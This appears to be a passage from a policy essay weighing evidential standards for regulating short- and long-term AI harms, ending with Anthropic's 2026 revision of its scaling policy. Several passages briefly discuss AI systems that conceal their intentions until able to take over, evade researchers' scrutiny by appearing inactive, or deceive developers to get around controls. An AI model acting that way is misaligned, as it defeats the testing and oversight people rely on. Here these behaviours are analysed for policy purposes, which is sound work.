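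If the regulator called the slow harm grave, a plausible scenario would be enough to permit the change, even if both probabilities were only 1%. The change would then cost 10 to prevent an expected harm of 0.8. The decision would depend on what the regulator called the harm rather than how likely it was.

Researchers could gather better evidence in less than a decade. AI companies already hold records of how individual users' conversations change over months or years, and independent researchers could study these records if the law gave them access while protecting users' privacy. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms, which could include harmful changes of this kind.

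Narrower rules need less evidence in the meantime. Інше ТВ reports that New York has banned chatbots from posing as human when talking to children, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. In the example above, a rule that cost only 2 and prevented half of each harm would be worthwhile for either the short-term harm or the slow harm alone.

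## Objections from fairness, public justification and abuse

The evidence a regulator requires affects whose complaints lead to action and who has to give something up. Some objections to the unequal standard are about these effects, and would remain even if regulators could estimate every probability correctly.

### Fairness to people already harmed

Suppose a benefits office uses a faulty program to detect fraud, and the people it wrongly accuses complain. Under the unequal standard, they need strong evidence before a regulator may act, while someone who fears a disaster in 2080 needs only a plausible scenario. The case that this is unfair has three premises:

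1. A government owes equal consideration to everyone a harm may affect.
2. It fails to give equal consideration if it demands more evidence from one group for no reason connected with what that group stands to lose.
3. The unequal standard demands more from identifiable people harmed now than from the advocates of people who may never be harmed at all.

The best reply is that burdens of proof should be unequal when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The philosopher Huw Price argues this in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, and adds that anyone who calls it unfair has misunderstood risk management. He cites criminal trials and Heather Douglas's example of emergency rooms, which treat many people for heart attacks they are not having in order to miss as few real ones as possible.

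But a heart attack can kill within hours, so the emergency room sets a low bar for a short-term harm. Price's reply justifies different standards for harms of different sizes, as does the argument from numbers, that a catastrophe would hurt far more people. If a measure costs 10 and each victim would lose 1, the measure is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 50% for 20 victims, or 1% for 1,000. This calculation gives every victim's loss the same weight, so it is consistent with the first premise, but it favours future people only if there are more of them.

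Another argument for accepting weaker evidence of long-term harms is that future people can't vote, sue or complain. That is a good reason to appoint someone to speak for them, but not to lower the standard of evidence. When a court appoints a guardian to bring a small child's claim, the standard of proof stays the same.

Many present victims are hardly better placed to speak for themselves. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe how the Dutch tax administration used AI risk profiles to accuse families of fraud and demand large repayments, which wrongly pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. They also describe a health program meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. A patient, like a rejected job applicant, could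 not have discovered this alone.

A given loss also hurts poorer people more. If η, the term for this in Ramsey's formula, is 1 and the victims in Case A have a fifth of the income of the people who would pay for the measure, the same small loss hurts the victims five times as much. The harm of 20 then counts as 100, and the threshold falls from 50% to 10%. Fairness can therefore require a lower threshold for a short-term harm than an analyst would set by adding up money.

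The objection succeeds where people are asked for strong evidence that they have no way to get. Requiring stronger evidence for future harms would not help them, but requiring the benefits office to open its records would.

### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

People burdened by a precaution may ask why they should accept someone else's forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state may not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who uses a forecast to restrict people must be able to justify it to them, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, where nobody has to bet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments may not base restrictions on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, because forecasters can't justify those estimates.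 Companies may still use such forecasts in their own decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think justification matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. The companies and researchers who build on these models would bear the burden, while any protection would benefit everyone.

Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate much existing law. Past regulation supports him. Reserve Mining had reasonable grounds to doubt that swallowing its fibres caused cancer, and four of the nine judges in *Ethyl* would have struck down the limits on lead.

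A defender could weaken the principle so that people need only accept how a government makes its decisions. People who disagree about lead may still agree that an expert agency should act when it finds a significant risk, publishes its reasoning and answers to the courts. Unlike the strict version, which rules out too much, this one would allow most existing law. But it would also allow a legislature to adopt a rule against a distant harm in the same way.

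The weaker version still excludes numerical forecasts given without reasons. It also counts against Tokson's own suggestion that governments follow maximin when a catastrophe is possible, because many reasonable people reject a rule that ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

Another reply is that inaction also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. The people of Duluth did not choose to drink mining waste, and an AI catastrophe would kill people who never used AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that Sunstein's principle against catastrophe would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence, and considers how precaution applies under international human rights law. It also cites *Artegodan*, in which the EU's General Court held that authorities must put public health, safety and the environment before economic interests.

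Reasonable people can disagree about whether a product is safe. If the state could neither restrict nor permit the product without a justification that nobody could reasonably reject, it would be as paralysed as under the strong precautionary principle. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this by placing the burden of justification on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This has some merit, since the state can fine and imprison people. But it can't be an absolute rule, because governments ban drunk driving even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone.

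A regulator could count the loss of freedom as an extra cost. If this doubled C in Case B, the threshold would rise from 1% to 2%. The cost would still fall unevenly, which is a reason to compensate those who bear it, whether the harm is near or distant.

### Abuse of a low bar

A low evidential standard may admit scenarios that no evidence could refute. Suppose someone claims that an AI system will hide its intentions until it is strong enough to take over. We would expect such a system to behave well in every test, but we would expect the same of a harmless one. Good test results therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the probability of the claim unchanged.

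The fear of concealment has some basis, since Tokson mentions a system that learned to avoid researchers' scrutiny by appearing inactive. People who expect concealment can make their claim testable by predicting what should happen first, for example that weaker systems will behave worse when they appear to treat a situation as unmonitored. Regulators should be suspicious of anyone who can't name an observation that would lower their estimate of the risk.

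Established companies might also use a low standard of evidence to keep out competitors. In May 2023, AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that the signatories wanted institutions that would consolidate the status quo. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes how executives who overstate a danger and how hard it is to manage could persuade regulators that only they can manage it, and so be allowed to shape their own oversight.

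Compliance costs can have the same effect even if nobody intends it. A licence fee of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million.

The evidence about motives is mixed. Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the statement and collect signatures, reply that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees warning regulators. That would be odd for a company trying to spread alarm, although a company could exaggerate a distant danger while concealing faults in its current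 products. A regulator can learn more by asking which companies a proposed rule would protect than by guessing why its supporters favour it.

### Manufactured doubt

A high standard of evidence gives companies a reason to make the evidence look weaker than it is, and the tobacco industry tried to change the standard itself. *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) uses industry documents to show how Philip Morris worked through lawyers and public relations firms to promote "sound science" in the United States and Europe. The company recruited other industries to hide its own role. According to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2001), where Glantz worked, the company also helped form a coalition meant to look like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers.

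In Europe, Philip Morris promoted research rules called "Good Epidemiology Practices", which the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first proposed. Ong and Glantz found that the company's version would have made it impossible to conclude that secondhand smoke causes disease. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* describes these campaigns as demanding unrealistic levels of evidence.

Such a rule can easily be written to sound like good scientific practice. Suppose regulators agreed to disregard any study in which exposure less than doubled the risk of a disease. Small increases are more likely than large ones to be due to errors in a study. But if 20 million non-smokers were exposed to smoke, and it raised their risk of the disease by a quarter from 1 in 200, the regulators would ignore 25,000 extra cases.

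Oil companies had good evidence about a more distant harm. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the warming that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists projected between 1977 and 2003 with what happened later. Most of the projections were accurate, and they were at least as good as those of academics and governments. A conference paper with the same title (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) adds that the company's scientists correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable. The research team's leaders told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that ExxonMobil still continued to sow doubt in public.

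The waiting formula treats q, the chance that decisive evidence arrives in time, as a fact about the science, but in these cases q depended partly on companies that gained from delay. A company may also avoid creating evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

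The paper also compares recent arguments about AI with older ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the U.S. Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The letter against SB 1047 is much like these statements. But people would also call the evidence for a false alarm too weak, and they would be right. The resemblance is a reason to check who produced the evidence, but not to assume that the critics are lying.

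Some people who ask for more evidence on AI have a stake in the outcome. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, five of the 17 researchers who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, including Meta's vice president of AI research, did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. A later version of *Pitfalls* says that several of them have unlisted affiliations but does not name the companies. Their argument that highly committal policies need strong evidence may still be correct, but readers should have been told about those ties.

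Misleading studies can push the apparent probability of a harm across either bar. Suppose honest evidence makes a harm 97% likely, and the law requires 95%. If the manufacturer publishes three misleading studies that each halve the odds, the harm will seem only 80% likely, and the regulator can't act. With a bar of 50%, the studies would have made no difference. Suppose another harm is really 0.2% likely and the bar is 1%. Three alarmist studies that each double the odds would raise the apparent probability to about 1.6%, and the regulator would act. In both directions, misleading studies are most likely to succeed when the honest estimate is already close to the bar.

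### Relabelling a harm

Under the unequal standard, the parties can also change how much evidence is required by describing the harm differently. People who want regulation will call the harm long-term and grave, while the company will call it short-term.

| | Short-term description | Long-term description |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring program | Some applicants lose a job this year | Whole groups fall further behind for generations |
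| AI model skilled at hacking | Criminals steal data | Society loses control of its infrastructure |
| Leaded petrol | Factory workers are poisoned | A whole population slowly absorbs lead |

Both descriptions in each row may be true. Swoboda and colleagues report the view that AI could cause a disaster by gradually worsening problems it already creates. If so, the near and distant harms are stages of the same process. They also find that people on both sides of the debate use terms such as "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, so a party may relabel a harm without noticing.

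Campaigners may want to present the same harm as immediate to the public and as distant to the regulator. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that people worry more about AI when they hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

Companies can relabel a harm by dividing it up. The manufacturer in Case B could say that each year's sales add only 20 to the eventual harm of 1,000, which is no more than the harm in Case A and hardly grave. The action threshold would stay at 1%, because restricting the substance for 50 years costs 10, or 0.2 a year, and 0.2/20 is 1%. Companies and campaigners can exaggerate C and H too, but others can check those figures, whereas no one can measure whether a harm that begins this year and grows for decades is "really" short-term.

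### Whether distant harms crowd out present ones

Critics also object that focusing on distant harms takes attention away from present ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts people's arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes the complaint that elites' theatrical focus on extinction crowds out more concrete harms.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

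The researchers find little support for either step. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in a single year, but the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Governor Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. Legislators therefore kept addressing present harms, though they might have passed more laws if they had spent no time on SB 1047. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

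An experiment can provide the missing comparison. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets of headlines would differ only in content.

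The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
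| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly, though usually by no more than chance could explain, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The drop did not recur in the larger third study, and a simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

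*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", but they don't prove that much. Participants could rate every harm highly, but legislators have limited time and agencies have only so many inspectors. The experiments also added headlines about extinction without removing any others, whereas a newspaper that prints one story has less room for the next. Participants read only five headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

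Work on AI also competes with other causes for money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the debate affects how much people give to causes such as poverty, global health and climate change.

A low standard of evidence for distant harms could worsen the shortage of staff. Investigating each plausible scenario takes inspectors away from other work, even if the agency never issues a regulation.

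### Measures that serve both

Concerns about present and long-term harms compete less if the same measures address both. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red teaming can reveal toxic answers, which harm people now, and it can also reveal how easily someone could manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. The paper also argues that once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new threats instead of starting again.

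Brauner and Chan say both kinds of harm arise because developers don't know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended and because competition pushes companies to release them without enough testing. They recommend public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety research.

An audit system, like the design change for companion chatbots, can be worth its cost when both harms are counted, even if neither harm alone would justify it.

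Sætra and Danaher compare dealing with short-term and long-term harms to running a chemical company that has to prevent spills today while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business. Well-trained managers would plan for both, in proportion to the risk. They could also acknowledge a risk but tolerate it for now, so taking a distant harm seriously need not mean spending much on it. Sætra and Danaher accept that if attention is scarce, it might be right to suppress some concerns, but they want the two sides to argue openly about whether it is. They doubt this will persuade critics who see talk of extinction as a cover for a political agenda.

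Sometimes the two aims conflict. Swoboda and colleagues note that someone worried about current harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while under some models of existential risk this would be ineffective. Open models are a harder case. Tokson and colleagues note that laws against present harms might deter open-source development, and they count this as an advantage because such development is hard to regulate. But outside researchers can examine an open model for bias without asking a company's permission, so restricting open models to prevent a future catastrophe could make present harms harder to detect.

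## Matching the strength of a measure to the strength of the evidence

A ban on releasing open AI models would cost far more than a duty to report how people misuse them, yet the unequal standard requires the same evidence for both. The main alternative to two fixed standards of evidence is to require stronger evidence for costlier measures, whether the harm is near or distant. The action threshold, C/(eH), already rises with the cost of the measure. But it compares a single measure with doing nothing, while regulators can usually choose among several measures of different strengths.

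### A ladder for Case B

Suppose the regulator in Case B has four options. The harm is still 1,000 and the restriction still costs 10, but the restriction now prevents only half the harm.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the step below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Mandatory testing | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 1.1% |
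| Restriction | 10 | 0.5 | 2% | 2.3% |
| Ban | 100 | 0.95 | 10.5% | 20% |

The regulator should move up a step only if the extra prevention is worth the extra cost. If measure 2 is the stronger and measure 1 the weaker, that means:

p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((e₂ − e₁) × H)

The ban becomes a better choice than the restriction when the probability of harm exceeds 90/(0.45 × 1,000), or 20%. A regulator that compared the ban only with doing nothing would impose it too early. At a probability of 15%, the ban prevents 142.5 of harm on average and costs 100, a gain of 42.5, while the restriction prevents 75 and costs 10, a gain of 65.

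If the same four measures applied to a harm of 20, as in Case A, the regulator should require reports when the probability of harm is above 25% and tests when it is above about 56%. No probability would justify a stronger measure. So even a modest short-term harm can justify a cheap measure on fairly weak evidence.

Regulators of power lines have responded to uncertain evidence with modest measures. In 1989, when nobody knew whether the electromagnetic fields around the lines harmed people, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University proposed "prudent avoidance", or reducing exposure where this cost little. Colorado later told its utilities to consider steps such as burying lines or routing them away from crowded areas. The state could do this without determining how dangerous the fields were or setting a numerical limit.

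### When the probability is a range

Scientists may be able to give only a range for p. If they agree that it lies between 3% and 15%, the restriction is the best choice throughout that range, and the regulator can ignore their remaining disagreement. A range of 0.2% to 4% is harder to act on because it crosses three thresholds. The table adds the cost of each measure to the harm it fails to prevent, and the last column shows how far each measure could fall short of the best choice.

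| Measure | Expected loss at 0.2% | Expected loss at 4% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Reporting duty | 2.1 | 39.3 | 9.3 |
| Mandatory testing | 2.8 | 37 | 7 |
| Restriction | 11 | 30 | 9 |
| Ban | 100.1 | 102 | 98.1 |

Under Stewart's rule, a regulator would choose the restriction, which has the smallest expected loss at the worst probability in the range. Under minimax regret, the regulator would choose testing, which has the smallest maximum shortfall. A regulator who thinks the two ends of the range equally likely would also choose testing, since their average is 2.1%. The choice of rule still matters, but now only for deciding between these neighbouring measures, since none of the rules supports the ban.

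The costs and effects of the measures are uncertain too. If the restriction prevented only 30% of the harm, the probability of harm would have to exceed 4.5% for the restriction to be better than testing. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends Robust Decision Making for such cases. With this method, analysts try each policy in hundreds of plausible futures to find out where it fails, instead of first agreeing on a forecast.

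### Duties that produce evidence

The ladder undervalues reports and tests because it counts only the harm they prevent directly. Suppose testing also has a 50% chance of revealing a real harm in time for a ban, and never identifies a harmless substance as harmful. Testing is then better than doing nothing whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.2%, rather than 1%. Most of the 15 goals that Casper and colleagues propose for AI regulation are duties that produce evidence.

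Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, explain why AI developers in particular should have to report incidents. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next, while the police may see the attack without knowing that a model was involved. For most kinds of incident, only developers can see the early signs, and they have the least incentive to report them.

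Gomez and colleagues examined the EU AI Act and SB 53, which California passed in 2025 after SB 1047 failed. On their reading, both laws mostly require actual harm before a developer must report an incident. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The weights are the numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can remove its safeguards. They found one clear exception in SB 53, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and a partial one in the EU law, for violations of fundamental rights.

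They propose that incidents should be escalated before any harm when three conditions hold together:

- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe, irreversible harm is highly probable unless someone acts.
- Nobody can see both the source of the risk and the harm it leads to.

The second condition is too strict for a measure that imposes as little burden as a report. In Case B, a reporting duty is worthwhile at a probability of 0.5%, which is not high. The World Health Organization's rules, which the researchers use as their model for early reporting, are less demanding. A country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill, without first showing that an epidemic is likely.

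Gomez and colleagues also designed eight criteria and tried them on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. This test can't show how many cases the two laws will miss, because it covered only ten incidents, which the researchers chose and judged themselves. Lawyers can check the finding about the laws directly, because it depends on the laws' wording.

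Rules based on incidents are difficult to apply to slow harms, such as those from companion chatbots. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but there is no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track losses from fraud and issue an alert when these exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would have to choose that tolerance carefully, because if only an increase triggered action, they would in effect accept the level of harm that existed when monitoring began.

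### If-then commitments

A regulator or company can also decide in advance which finding will trigger which measure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach for AI companies in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model.

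In his main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a chance of success above 10% might count as substantial. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from getting such help. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

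People who expect the capability soon can accept the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the first group expects the safeguards soon and the second expects to pay for little more than tests. In Case B, a regulator who puts the probability of harm at 1.5% could require testing now and announce a restriction that will take effect if the substance is found in deep groundwater. Both measures fit the ladder if that discovery would raise the probability to 10%.

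Tests of whether an AI model could help a novice build a biological weapon are limited because nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to build and release a real one. Testers set easier tasks instead, such as biology exams. A model that fails the exam probably can't guide a novice, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Easy tests are therefore much better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one.

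Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest the capability is near. The faster conditions change, the larger the buffer should be. Suppose phasing out the substance in Case B takes five years. The phase-out has to begin at 62% of the dangerous level if the substance's concentration in groundwater grows by 10% a year, and at 13% if it grows by 50% a year.

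A trigger that comes too late can also make the measure less useful. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of border closures, which work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least about it. If delay reduces the share of harm a restriction prevents from 50% to 10%, the threshold for choosing it over doing nothing rises from 2% to 10%. The evidence may have improved by then, but justifying the measure also takes stronger evidence. Triggers that are too sensitive can cause repeated false alarms, which Mengesha notes damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

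Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit a few large disasters that safeguards could prevent, but are less useful for harms that build up through many small incidents. He also expects that testers will never be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability, and that voluntary commitments will not be enough to keep risks low.

### Rules that expire and rules that nobody revises

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the authorities renew it. A review clause, like the one in Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement, requires them to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force while they do so. Either can make it safer to act on limited evidence.

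A sunset clause suits Case A, where a few months should produce good evidence. In Case B, a five-year rule could lapse because nobody had fallen ill, even though nobody would expect illness for another 45 years. A review clause is safer there, provided the reviewers look at groundwater measurements and laboratory results rather than the number of people who have fallen ill.

Without such clauses, officials may never revisit a rule. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change, partly because political agreement is hard to reach. They also suggest that early rules are likely to contain mistakes. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.

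Kolt and colleagues looked at four prominent sets of AI rules from the United States, China and the European Union. All four can be changed, but none specifies what information would lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before it added a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. They don't consider this necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. A legislature could still name a few findings that would force a review, without deciding the review's outcome in advance.

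### Bonds and pathways

In 1990 the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that a company should deposit money before doing something with uncertain environmental effects. The deposit, called an assurance bond, would cover the worst damage experts thought possible. The company would get money back as it showed that the damage would be smaller or not happen. If damage did occur, the authorities would use the bond for repairs and compensation.

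This puts the burden of proof on the company and rewards it for investigating the danger, though a bond cannot repair an irreversible harm. It also lets the regulator act without agreeing on a probability, but that makes it expensive. In Case B, the bond would be 1,000. If borrowing the money cost the manufacturer two percentage points more than the deposit earned, the bond would cost 20 a year, while the restriction costs 10 in total. Any manufacturer earning less than 20 a year from the substance would give it up. A bond equal to the expected loss would cost only 1 a year if p is 5%, but the regulator would again need to estimate p.

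Bonds can also secure promises. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their if-then plans. They could post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when one of their triggers was met. The expected loss from forfeiting the bond only has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise. If a company would save 100 by ignoring a trigger and had a 50% chance of not being caught, a bond of more than 200 would be enough.

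For long-lasting problems, planners can combine several triggers. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who work on water management in the Netherlands, published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, such as the sea level at which a dike would no longer protect a town. They then map the routes from one measure to the next and monitor conditions so that they can switch in time. To preserve option value, they also try to avoid early steps that would rule out later ones.

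Preparing for a later step can make that step cheaper. If manufacturers in Case B developed a substitute that cut the cost of a ban from 100 to 30, the ban would become preferable to the restriction at a probability of about 4.4% instead of 20%. The regulator should count the development cost when deciding whether to fund the substitute, but once the substitute exists, much weaker evidence is enough to justify the ban.

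### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy based on if-then commitments. It promised to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, but dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. But Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that stronger protection, such as security against theft by hostile states, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt it if its competitors do or if Anthropic has a clear lead over them. The company also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

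Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies are finished.
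- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the policy's revision, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company into a very damaging pause. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

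Critics replied that the commitment had failed as soon as it became inconvenient. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* objects that Anthropic says it "cannot" make certain commitments alone when it means it will not. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Transformer that if Anthropic stopped training advanced models while others continued, it would lose credibility when talking about risks. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which a company without fixed limits drifts into danger through a series of small excuses.

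In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the company's honesty but thinks it broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The written policy was less firm, since by its second version it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross the threshold first.

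The argument about competitors concerns e, the share of the harm that a measure prevents. Suppose a pause by one company costs 100 and prevents only 5% of a harm of 1,000, because rivals build similar models anyway. Its threshold is 100/50, or 200%, so no evidence could justify it. A law that made every company pause might cost 300 and prevent 95% of the harm, which gives a threshold of about 32%. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, it had good reason to abandon a unilateral pause and has good reason to campaign for such a law. Williams and Freund think its efforts so far fall short of what its own argument requires.

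They still prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not have kept. But Anthropic continues to set its own goals and judge its own progress, and outsiders review its risk reports only in limited circumstances. Under the old policy, Anthropic also decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, bore the consequences if it had, and could rewrite the policy. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. A law could separate these roles by having an independent tester decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and allowing only the legislature to change that threshold.
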